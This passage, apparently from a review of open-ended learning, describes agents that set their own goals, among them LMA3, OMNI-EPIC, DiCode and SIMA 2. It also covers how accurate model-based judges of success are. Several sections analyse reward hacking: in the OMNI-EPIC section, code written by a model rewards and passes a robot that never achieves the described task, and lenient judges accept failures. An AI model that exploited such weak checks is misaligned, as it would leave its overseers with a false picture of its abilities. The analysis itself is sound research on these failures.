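To measure the effect of imagining goals, the researchers kept 64 of the 256 sentences out of the partner's descriptions and used them as test goals. Averaged over ten runs, agents that imagined goals succeeded on 76% of attempts at these, compared with 51% for agents that never did. Some of the gain came from learning to grow plants. The partner described growing animals but never plants, so the agent at first treated plants like animals and brought them food as often as water. Its reward function correctly recognised when a plant had grown,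 so only water earned a reward. Once the agent began setting itself plant-growing goals, it learned to bring water more often.

The gain depended on a reward function that could work on sentences it had never been trained on, and a policy that could use its output. Both networks processed the scene one object at a time, so what the agent learned about one object carried over to others. When the policy network instead took in the whole scene at once, success on the test goals was 15% with imagining and 17% without.

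### When an invented phrase is impossible or meaningless

The recombination rule produced 136 new phrases. Of these, 56 were test goals. The others included nonsense such as "go bottom top" and "grasp red blue thing", and sentences that make sense but are impossible in Playground, such as "grow red lamp". An agent that chooses "grow red lamp" carries food or water to the lamp, which never grows. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child feeding a doll and count it as useful exploration. It also uses up training time, so they varied the mixture of phrases to measure the cost:

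| Phrases the agent imagines | Success on test goals, compared with never imagining |
|---|---|
| The rule's own output: 56 test goals and 80 others | Clearly higher |
| Half of the rule's output | Higher |
| Only the 64 test goals | Higher, about the same as the rule's own output |
| The 56 test goals and about twice as many others, the extra ones being random strings of words | No significant difference |
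| Only random strings of words | No significant difference |

The agent still benefited from 56 useful phrases when 80 useless ones were mixed in, but about 160 useless ones cancelled the benefit. No admission filter removed the useless phrases. The researchers suggest training several reward functions and dropping the phrases on which they disagree. That could catch "go bottom top", but probably not "grow red lamp", since all the reward functions might agree on what a bigger lamp would look like. They also suggest favouring goals on which the agent is making progress, which would exclude "grow red lamp".

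The test goals show that a designer can't reliably prevent a goal by leaving out its sentence, though the researchers weren't studying control. The partner never mentioned any of the 64 goals, yet the agent reinvented 56 of them from words it had heard in other sentences. It couldn't form the other eight because they all contained the word "flower", which the partner never used. Removing a word is a firm limit on the goals an agent can name, but not on what it does, as it could still water a flower while pursuing "grow any plant".

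### LMA3: a language model in three roles

IMAGINE needs a partner that knows the right descriptions, and its rule for composing goals can only swap words. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, replaced both with the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They describe ChatGPT as a crude model of human interests and common sense.

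LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a kitchen that exists only as text, with ingredients, tools and furniture. There are 143 possible actions, such as slicing the red apple, of which 30 to 50 are available at any moment. An episode lasts 25 steps, and the kitchen is identical at the start of each one. The language model has three roles:

- As relabeller, it reads the record of an episode and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
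- As goal generator, it reads the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then proposes a new high-level goal and a sequence of two to four of those goals as subgoals.
- As reward function, it reads the episode again and answers yes or no for the high-level goal, each subgoal and each of the relabeller's claims.

Unless the model has misread the record, the agent has already achieved the goals that the relabeller gives it, just as Alice had already achieved the goals she set in asymmetric self-play. The generator's high-level goals may be unachievable, because subgoals that work separately may not work in sequence.

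The learning method is deliberately simple, partly because calls to the model cost about $240 per run. The agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that achieved each goal. To pursue a high-level goal, it plays the stored sequences for the subgoals in turn, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then tries random actions, favouring rare ones. For the first 4,000 episodes it practises only goals it has already discovered, and after that the goal generator supplies its goals.

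After 10,000 episodes, an agent had collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, including "slice a yellow potato", "cook two red ingredients" and "refrigerate the yellow apple". The count overstates the number of skills, since some goals, such as "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife", describe the same skill. To check for goals that people would recognise, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 of their own, nearly all of them one action on one object, and used a program to search the agents' stored sequences for ones that achieved them. LMA3 had sequences for 98% of these goals, compared with 100% for an agent trained directly on them. LMA3's score was lower before this search because the relabeller had sometimes described other parts of the same episodes.

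The goal generator contributed little to these results. The score was also 98% without the generator and the more abstract prompt examples, and the generator only slightly increased the diversity of the goals. Nearly all of its high-level goals were recipes, which the researchers attribute to the world being limited to one kitchen.

### Errors in the model's reward function

Colas and colleagues checked the reward function against human labels on 100 episodes. It missed 9% of the 56 real successes (about five episodes) and accepted 9% of the 44 real failures (about four). These counts are small, so the estimates are rough. The true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be between 4% and 21%.

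The learning rule can make a false acceptance permanent. Suppose the agent has a correct seven-action sequence for "slice and cook a red ingredient", and the model wrongly accepts a four-action sequence that skips the slicing. The agent keeps the shorter sequence and, because the kitchen never changes, repeats the mistake every time it uses that goal. The same model also judged how well agents had mastered the goals they discovered, so some of those successes may be false too.

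The LMA3 prompt includes examples that teach the model to reject bad goals. The examples answer "no" to "cook an omelet", because the game has no omelettes, and to the meaningless "achieved goal: do xx". IMAGINE had no equivalent instruction and had to learn from its partner's silence. But written examples can also pass on a designer's mistakes. One example for the relabeller lists a potato as cut at step 84, although the agent only picks it up at that step and slices it at step 85. A model that copied this mistake could end a stored sequence one action too early. Colas and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

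### Swapping the eleven examples

The prompt for the relabeller contained two sample episodes with 11 example goals in total. One version used simple goals, such as "roast a white onion". The other used the same episodes with goals that were more abstract or combined several actions, such as "use the oven for the second time", "open three containers" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". The researchers call these examples human advice.

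With the abstract examples, agents discovered a much wider variety of goals over five runs. More goals combined several actions or repeated one, and slightly more referred to a category, such as "ingredient" or "container", instead of a particular object. Agents also found more goals that no other agent had found. But they did no better on the 69 human-written goals, scoring 98% compared with 99% for the simple examples.

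The 11 short examples therefore changed what the agents looked for in their own behaviour but had little effect on whether they could do the basic chores. The swap also replaced the written reasoning that introduced the examples, which may have contributed to the change. When the prompts asked for answers without reasoning first, diversity fell sharply and the score on the 69 goals dropped to 96%.

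### What a designer steers, and "tidy the kitchen"

IMAGINE's vocabulary firmly limits the goals it can compose, while LMA3 has no such limit and its goals use words that appear nowhere in the game's own text. One agent-discovered goal was "waste food". Nobody had asked for it, and nothing in the prompts ruled it out, since the relabeller was asked for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" goals. A designer could add a sentence forbidding waste, but the model would have to interpret it. However, a person can find the goal immediately by searching the list for "waste", which is much easier than finding a bad landscape among POET's terrain networks.

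The list doesn't show what the agent has learned to do for each phrase. Suppose the counter holds a knife, two potatoes and an apple, and the goal is "tidy the kitchen". This could mean clearing the counter or putting everything where it belongs. Putting all four objects in the dishwasher satisfies only the first reading. LMA3 might well try this, since "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher" was among its discovered goals.

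With IMAGINE's method, the designer would use the partner's descriptions to choose how a goal is interpreted. If the partner says "you tidy the kitchen" when the potatoes are in the cupboard but not when they are in the dishwasher, the reward function can learn the difference from these examples. If no training scene included potatoes in the dishwasher, the reward for that outcome would depend on how the network generalises.

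In LMA3, the language model decides whether a goal has been achieved, and the designer can only instruct it or show it worked examples. If the model accepts both a strict and a loose reading of "tidy up the kitchen", the learning rule favours the easier one because it keeps the shortest successful sequence of actions. A very loose reading might accept putting away just the knife, which takes three actions: pick it up, open the drawer and put it in. Putting four objects into three closed containers takes eleven. LMA3's own version of the goal was "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer", which can be checked but reduces tidying to one knife. A designer who saw only "tidy up the kitchen" would overestimate the agent. Writing the goal as program code forces a choice between the readings, although the choice may be wrong.

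### Does a language model know what people find worth doing?

LMA3 relies on the model's sense of what people care about, and its cooking and tidying goals suggest that the model supplies recognisably human content. They don't show whether it would also choose among goals as a person does. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a potion-making game. On each of 144 turns, the player freely chose one of six potions to attempt and then guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. Players were not told that they would later be tested on all the recipes.

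People gradually explored the potions and then tended to rehearse the recipes in rotation. They chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured the easy potions more strongly, and most models repeated their previous choice more often than people. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed more potions successfully than people during free play, but did much worse in the surprise test because they had kept to recipes they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour, but its choices varied less than people's. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as a human participant, helped little.

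The game had six fixed goals, so it didn't test whether models can invent good ones. Molinaro and colleagues say their results still need confirmation in applied settings, and they note that matching people isn't always desirable. Still, the result gives designers a reason not to let a language model alone decide how much practice each goal gets. LMA3 avoided part of this problem by drawing goals at random during its first 4,000 episodes.

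Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, base that decision on a measurement of progress. Their agent picks which goals to practise from a large set supplied in plain language, rather than inventing its own. A language model with an added output layer learns to predict the agent's success rate C on each goal g. Each goal's score is the absolute change in this prediction over the last N updates, |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|, so if the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.3. If the predictions are accurate, an impossible goal and a goal decided by a coin toss both score zero, because practice doesn't change the success rate on either.

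Measuring progress on each goal separately would take too many attempts. MAGELLAN shares evidence between sentences with similar meanings, so practice on one goal also updates the predictions for related ones. Gaven and colleagues report that their agent mastered every goal in a text world called Little-Zoo. Earlier ways of estimating progress failed unless experts had first sorted the goals into groups. The designer still sets the list of goals, and the agent decides only the order in which to practice them.

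### Steering with a character description

A designer can also describe the agent's character instead of listing goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each ran for 30 hours without an assigned task. A text file described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. The island and the model's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept the notes it had written.

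All 13 agents started from the same state, but their histories diverged. They built towers, drew patterns with cubes and made up versions of bowling and basketball. Eight recorded reaching the island's highest point. One never recorded jumping while moving, never set foot on a raised platform, and spent most of its time arranging cubes into shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat. Afterwards, the experienced agents generally did better than fresh ones on four measured goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. Training had not changed the underlying model, so the improvement came from the notes.

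This gives the designer something to edit as well as read. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the notes on a technique, performance fell on the goal that needed it, and when they deleted a false belief, performance improved. But the description of a curious character did not let them control whether a particular copy would climb hills or draw sailboats. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that the implementation or system prompt always constrains such an agent's goals, even a prompt as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". Copies under the same constraint can still behave quite differently, as the 13 on the same island did.

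## OMNI-EPIC: environments, rewards and success tests written as code

Measures of learning progress, such as MAGELLAN's, don't distinguish useful goals from trivial ones. OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness) uses a language model to filter out the trivial ones. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (OMNI with environments programmed in code), uses language models to write each task as a Python program that contains the world, the reward and the test for success.

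### A filter for dull tasks

Researchers had often tried to define interestingness with a formula, but an agent can raise a novelty score by producing many trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) instead relied on a language model trained on human writing, on the premise that people write about what interests and bores them.

OMNI first estimates the agent's learning progress on each task. It keeps a moving average of the agent's success rate and a second average that lags behind the first, then takes the absolute difference between them after an adjustment that magnifies changes at low success rates. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model then labels the others interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001, so if two tasks show equal progress and only one is boring, the agent practises the boring one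 about once for every thousand attempts at the other.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring ones that only changed a number ("collect 7 wood") and 1,023 that the agent always failed. These are the medians of ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time:

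| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned, of the 105 possible ones | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on the interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| By learning progress and the language model's filter (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

Although OMNI's agent rarely practised the boring tasks, it also learned more of them, probably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood is close to being able to collect seven. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

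OMNI did almost as well as a version with an ideal filter that the researchers built. But every boring task in Crafter was redundant because it repeated a task, combined two tasks or gave an existing task another name. The prompt also included examples of the right choices. The result therefore shows that a language model can recognise redundancy, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell which of two quite different tasks is more worth learning.

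In a further experiment, the language model GPT-4 also invented the tasks, for a simulated robot in a realistic kitchen. It wrote each task as a sentence and as a sequence of object states that a program could check. One task was "Slice the potato with the knife". Its sequence required the potato to be visible, the knife to be visible, and the potato to be sliced, but did not check that the knife did the slicing. OMNI learned more tasks than two methods that drew on random combinations of states, most of which were too hard.

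### One task's path through OMNI-EPIC

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, gave the language model much more to write. Their agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive forwards and backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. It acts in PyBullet, an existing physics simulator. One task from their main training run, a bridge with gaps and moving segments, shows how the system works:

1. An archive stores every earlier task as a description and a program, marked as learned or failed. It began with three seed descriptions. By this point the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another whose segments moved up and down.
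2. The system picks an archived task at random and retrieves up to five learned and five failed tasks that resemble it. The language model Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting. Here it combined the two bridges.
3. The same model turns the description into Python. The program puts two platforms 25 metres apart, with six bridge segments between them that rise and fall by a metre every two seconds. The reward is 1 per step while the robot stays above the level of the platforms, and −1 otherwise, plus the speed at which it approaches the far platform. The attempt ends if the robot falls. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
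4. Another model, GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and answers yes or no to whether it is interesting. A "no" discards the task.
5. The robot trains for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts from a copy of the policy for the most similar learned task, which here was the bridge with moving segments.
6. A function in the program, get_success, checks whether the robot has done the task. Faldor and colleagues had first tried a vision model as judge but found it too inaccurate.
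7. A learned task enters the archive as a success, as this one did. A failed task goes back for one revision, such as a new reward or a simpler world, and enters the archive as a failure if the robot still can't do it.

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task, as POET did, whereas in OMNI one policy learned all the tasks. The researchers did not test whether an OMNI-EPIC policy trained on one task could do any of the others.

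### Two hundred tasks without training

Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 iterations without training any agents, treating every proposed task as learned. The tasks spread out from the seeds into groups that involved kicking balls, pushing objects to targets, fetching things and crossing difficult ground. Many had moving platforms, buttons or obstacles, which were absent from the seeds. They included a dodgeball game, waiting tables in a busy restaurant and clearing up a construction site.

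This run shows the range of the model's proposals, but it had no way of detecting impossible tasks. The published prompt states that the robot can't grab, pick up or carry objects and rules out tasks that need these skills, but the model still proposed some. In one, the robot has to bring back a ball that is too heavy to push all the way, and the description says that the robot "needs to lift/carry it". In another, the restaurant robot has to set tables with clean dishes.

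The construction-site task shows how the code can define a different task from the one described. In the description, the robot must pick up 15 pieces of debris and put each in the right bin. In the program, the bins are solid blocks. A piece counts as picked up once the robot has touched it, and as placed if it then touches its bin, even for a moment. This makes the task more feasible for a robot without hands.

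### The run with training and the ablations

Faldor and colleagues then did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check rejected 1. The archive influenced the proposals. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge, later bridge tasks left out the box. After it failed a course with obstacles, the system produced another with the same goal but fewer obstacles.

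The low rejection rate may be partly due to the wording of the check. A task passes if it meets any one of several conditions, such as being new, surprising, useful or "fun or engaging to watch".

The researchers also repeated the run with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version of the system | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Random archive tasks as examples, instead of similar ones | 5 |
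| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No mention of learnability in the proposer's prompt | 0 |

Each change was tried in a single run. For the last change, the altered prompt also contained a new instruction to "design rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains". That alone would make tasks harder, so the drop to zero doesn't isolate the effect of the learnability instruction.

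Robots that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63% of the tasks over five runs, compared with 37% for robots trained from scratch on the same tasks.

For the long runs without training, Faldor and colleagues measured diversity by placing every task on a two-dimensional grid according to its meaning and counting the occupied squares. The full system filled more squares than a version without the archive and a version without either interestingness check. Each version had only three runs, and in the shorter runs with training the differences were not always statistically significant.

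### Is the success test harder to cheat than the reward?

Reward hacking happens when an agent scores highly without doing what the designer meant. Faldor and colleagues argue that get_success is less vulnerable to this than the reward, because the robot's policy learns only from the reward. The program uses get_success only to decide whether the task was done.

This protects against a robot that exploits a quirk in the test by trial and error. It gives no protection when the test and the reward contain the same mistake, and the same model writes both in one program. Several of the published programs don't test what their descriptions say:

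| Task | Success according to the description | Success according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the moving bridge with gaps | The robot reaches the far platform, which is 3 metres across | The robot is within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre |
| Push a cube into a target zone | The cube is in the zone | The robot is in the zone |
| Push a box to a wall, climb on it and jump onto the wall | The robot is on top of the wall | The robot is touching the wall anywhere |

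In the bridge program, the model mistakenly halved the platform's thickness instead of its width. This made the test too strict, but the robot still passed.

The other two errors are more serious because they also appear in the reward. In the cube program, a variable named as the cube's distance to the zone holds the robot's distance instead. The robot earns reward for approaching the zone and a bonus for every step it spends inside, with or without the cube. In the wall program, the robot earns 10 points each time it touches the wall, so it could collect them repeatedly by bumping into the wall's side. In both cases, a robot that maximised the reward would also pass the test. A person who reads the code can find such mistakes, but a misleading variable name makes them easy to miss.

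The success test affects later training, though not training on the current task, because it determines which tasks the proposer treats as learned and which policies later tasks start from. If the robot passed by driving into the zone without the cube, the proposer could build harder cube-pushing tasks on a skill the robot didn't have.

Failures caused by faulty code can also mislead the proposer. Faldor and colleagues note that the robot failed some tasks because the reward was unsuitable or the world was built wrongly. In one program, the robot must kick a ball into a moving goal, and the attempt ends if the ball goes out of bounds. The ball starts exactly on a boundary, so the attempt ends as soon as the ball rolls slightly over it. The proposer could conclude from this failure that kicking at moving goals is too hard, although it also receives the code and might notice the error.

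Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people the task descriptions and videos of the robot's attempts, and the people agreed with the success test 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't separate tasks the test wrongly accepted from tasks it wrongly rejected, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would agree by chance. In the main run, the robot passed the test on 16 of the 22 tasks it attempted. If the videos showed those 22 attempts, somebody who answered "success" every time would also have agreed with the test 72.7% of the time.

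### A measure of progress that includes a model's opinion

The POET group measured progress with ANNECS, a count of new environments created and solved. Faldor and colleagues consider this incomplete because a system could raise the count with tasks nobody cares about. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, counts a task only if a language model also classifies it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC's count kept rising in all five training runs, which they call "a new high watermark" for the field.

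OMNI-EPIC's evaluation could be circular, because a language model's judgments of what is interesting shape the tasks, filter them and then help to score the system. However, OMNI-EPIC scored the same on ANNECS-OMNI, which counts only interesting tasks, as on the original ANNECS, because every task it learned counted as interesting. The full system also beat its two reduced versions on the original ANNECS, so its lead doesn't depend on the model's judgments in scoring.

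Both counts depend on the success tests. In POET, the designers wrote one fixed score and used it for every course. In OMNI-EPIC, a model writes a new success test for each task, and every test that is too lenient can add to the counts. A designer could correct for this by having people check a sample of the learned tasks and lowering the counts accordingly.

The runs were also short, and a steady rise over about 25 tasks is little evidence about what would happen after thousands. Faldor and colleagues claim this rise only for as long as they had the resources to run the system. The original POET's count also rose steadily for a long time before it levelled off.

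### What code can express in principle and in practice

Python is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Faldor and colleagues therefore argue that a system that writes Python could in principle create any environment a computer can simulate. They call this property Darwin completeness, and neither of POET's terrain encodings could have it.

In practice, the task space was much smaller, as the researchers acknowledge. Every program ran in PyBullet with the same robot and its six actions, and the prompt instructed the model not to change which software libraries the program used. The robot also had to be able to learn each task within two million steps. The simulator and the robot's body were the firmest limits on what the robot could practise.

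Faldor and colleagues see the fixed simulator as a temporary restriction and suggest letting the model download, modify or write simulators. This would remove a limit that applies no matter what the model proposes. The remaining restrictions would mostly be instructions, such as the line in the current prompt that tasks should "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". The heavy ball shows that the model doesn't always follow such instructions. A program that can install software could also affect the computer it runs on, so the designer would need to isolate it.

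Even in PyBullet, there are far too many possible programs to list, and the robot encounters only the kinds the model tends to write. Faldor and colleagues could not find the same environments online, but they can't rule out that the model is reproducing something similar from its training data.

### Eureka: people write the test and a model writes the reward

In Eureka (2023), by contrast, people supply the simulated world, the task and a measure of success, and a language model writes only the reward code. The model then revises that code based on how well agents trained with it score on that measure of success.

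This arrangement would catch the mistake in the cube program. A measure written by a person would record where the cube was, so a reward for driving the robot into the zone would score badly, and the model could use the low score to revise the reward. In OMNI-EPIC, the success test contained the same error as the reward, so it did not reveal the mistake.

Eureka can't invent new tasks, because people have to write a measure for each one. It helps a designer who knows what the agent should learn but finds it hard to write a reward that teaches it.

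### Dreaming in Code: invented levels for a fixed game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* presents DiCode, a system that uses generated programs to train an agent for a fixed target, the game Craftax. In Craftax, the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through increasingly dangerous floors. A language model writes practice levels as code. It can change the starting situation, for example by giving the agent better equipment, and rules such as how much damage an enemy does. But the game engine stays the same, and every goal is a combination of achievements already defined in the game.

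The archive stores each level with the agent's success rate on it. DiCode builds new levels from those that the agent completes at least half the time and whose existing variants all have success rates below 25%. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability. The language model reads the chosen level and the agent's results on it and in the real game, then writes a variant. In one case, it removed the ready-made workstations and nearby resources from a level that the agent had mastered, and made the goal harder. The agent spends 20% of its training steps in the unmodified game so that practice levels can't take up all of its training.

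The reward needed a correction. The game itself gives many easy rewards early on, for things like eating, and without a further incentive the agent collected these and ignored the level's goal. The language model then couldn't tell a level that was too hard from one the agent wasn't trying to complete. DiCode therefore pays a bonus for completing the goal:

B = max(d, 2R),

where R is the agent's average return in the real game during the previous cycle and d is a fixed minimum. If the agent averages 20 points in the game, the bonus is at least 40. The formula rises with the agent's ability, so the goal remains the largest single reward.

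After two billion steps, the agents played 1,024 unseen worlds of the real game. The full system and the baseline had eight runs each, and the other versions had five:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 |
| Random choice of which level to vary | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
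| Model chooses goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training without a curriculum | 41.59 |
| Model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

DiCode outperformed ordinary training, the best of the existing methods, by about 17%, and its advantage was larger on the later parts of the game. Its agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated two kinds of gnome in 15% and 11% of episodes, which agents trained by the other methods never did. When the levels to vary were chosen at random, both gnome rates fell below 1%, although the average return dropped only slightly.

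In DiCode, most of the gain came from changing the environment, since choosing goals alone barely beat ordinary training. Feedback was equally important, since a model that wrote levels without any information about the agent did no better than no curriculum. This agrees with the OMNI-EPIC run in which the proposer didn't see failed tasks, though DiCode's evidence is stronger because it comes from repeated runs and a test outside the generated levels.

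The systems differ most clearly in which parts of a task the model writes:

| System | World and rules | Goal | Reward | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI, kitchen version | People | Model | People | Model, as object states |
| Eureka | People | People | Model | People |
| OMNI-EPIC | Model, in a fixed simulator | Model | Model | Model |
| DiCode | Model, in a fixed game engine | Model, from the game's achievements | The game's own reward plus a bonus formula | The game's record of achievements |

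DiCode's model can still make a goal meaningless by making it too easy. It could write a level in which a gnome dies at the first blow, and the game would correctly record a victory. But training on this level wouldn't raise the agent's score in the unmodified game, so the designer could see that the level wasn't helping. OMNI-EPIC has no such outside measure, because Faldor and colleagues didn't want to fix in advance what the robot should learn.

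## Learned judges of whether a self-set task was done

Faldor and colleagues tried a vision model as OMNI-EPIC's judge, found it too inaccurate, and used success tests written as code instead. Such tests work when a program can read the state of the world, as in a physics simulator. In a commercial video game or a real kitchen, a program can't directly read the positions of objects. Researchers therefore increasingly use a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, to decide from a recording whether an attempt succeeded.

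### Why any task needs a judge for any task

A proposer that writes tasks as sentences can ask for "gather the berries" and then "extinguish the campfire", and each task needs its own test. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) shows how much work this takes for a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. In research environments, the team's tests read the game's internal state. Commercial games rarely expose it, so the team wrote programs that look for text on the screen, pixel colours or particular key presses. Someone has to write each program by hand, and it can only detect events that leave such traces. For other tasks, five people rated each video, because raters do not always agree.

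Neither method can keep up with a proposer that continuously invents tasks. Keeping up requires what the team calls a universal reward function, which can score any task. LMA3's language model did this in a text game, but it could read a written record of every episode. In a visual world, the judge must first work out from images what happened.

### A question, eight frames, yes or no

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated judging success as answering a yes-or-no question. They showed Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, eight frames taken one second apart and asked, for example, "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They fine-tuned the model's visual layers on videos in which people had marked the moment of success. Without fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was close to chance.

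They measured balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of real successes the judge accepts and the share of real failures it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. These are the results in a simulated playroom:

| Test | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Judge built for the playroom |
|---|---|---|
| New attempts at familiar tasks | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Familiar tasks attempted by new agents | 85.0% | 85.4% |
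| New tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |

Human raters reach about 88%, because they disagree with each other. The last row matters most for a system that sets its own tasks, because a proposer built to find new tasks keeps giving the judge tasks unlike the training tasks. One such task was to arrange objects in a square, when the training tasks had only asked for shapes such as arcs and triangles.

Judging attempts longer than eight seconds adds another source of error. In the playroom, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the judge accepted any of its clips. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of clips and its errors are independent, it wrongly accepts about 40% of failed attempts that contain ten clips.

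An imperfect judge can still be useful. In a test with a real robot arm, Du and colleagues used theirs to pick out successful human demonstrations of inserting and removing gears. Policies that imitated the selected demonstrations succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the task. But the people giving the demonstrations were not adapting their behaviour to the judge. Du and colleagues wanted a thorough study of false positives before anyone used such a model as a reward.

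### SIMA 2: one model sets the task and another scores it

SIMA 2 sees the game's screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. It is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model, fine-tuned mostly on recordings of people playing, and then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that programs could check. To test whether it could improve by itself, the SIMA Team put it in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that was absent from its training. The process works as follows:

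1. A Gemini model, the task setter, follows the running game and gives the agent an instruction that is probably achievable from the current situation.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. A separate Gemini model receives the video and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
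4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the task setter uses the results to choose further tasks.

The designers steered the task setter by prompting it to focus on skills that advance the game, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. The agent at first struggled with ASKA's crafting menu but learned to use it after the task setter concentrated on that menu.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), SIMA 2 can learn new games "without additional human-generated data" after its initial human demonstrations. The quoted phrase applies only to practice in the new game. People supplied the original gameplay and the prompts, and the team adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset.

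The team first tested the scorer with a fixed list of ASKA tasks and no task setter. The original agent passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. In photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, practice on city scenes raised scores on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks in natural landscapes.

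The same Gemini scorer that provided the training reward also measured all these gains. The report gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for it, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from better play rather than play the scorer wrongly rated as better. The team had already written screen-reading tests for ASKA and used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, but doesn't report the self-improved agent's results on them.

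A separate check supports the claim that the agent really learned. After the agent had practiced with the full system, people instructed it step by step through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence in which the game unlocks buildings and tools. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so the agent could not have built one by fooling the scorer. The check doesn't show how many of the rewards during practice were false.

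### How accurate the judges are

Published accuracies for these judges vary widely, and the choice of test explains much of the difference. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts collected from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. GPT-4o scored 0.69, whereas an earlier study had put it at 0.89 on data from one family of robots.

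The judges did well when the outcome was visible from which object had moved and badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one strong judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it often identified the doubtful point but still answered "success". In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. The model's reasoning was also longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so more reasoning is unlikely to fix the problem.

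Fine-tuning a model to detect robot failures didn't help outside the data used for tuning. All five fine-tuned judges in FailBench scored below the general models they were built from, two only marginally. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts from the same source, it labeled all but two as failures.

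*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer judge, which reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by the type of robot it had trained on. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random success above a random failure, was 0.993 on that type of robot and 0.890 on robots and laboratories it had never seen. The model it was built from, without this training, had an AUROC of 0.900 on the same unfamiliar attempts.

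### Why harder tasks make the same judge worse

Balanced accuracy combines two errors that have different effects on training. A judge's hit rate, t, is the share of real successes it accepts, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of real failures it accepts. *OSCAR* (2026) measured both for GPT-5 on 100 human-labelled robot clips. GPT-5 accepted 33 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures, so t was 0.66 and f was 0.10.

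Now let p be the solver's true success rate on a task. In N attempts, pN succeed, and the judge accepts ptN of them. The other (1 − p)N fail, and the judge accepts (1 − p)fN of those. The share of all rewards that are false is therefore

(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f).

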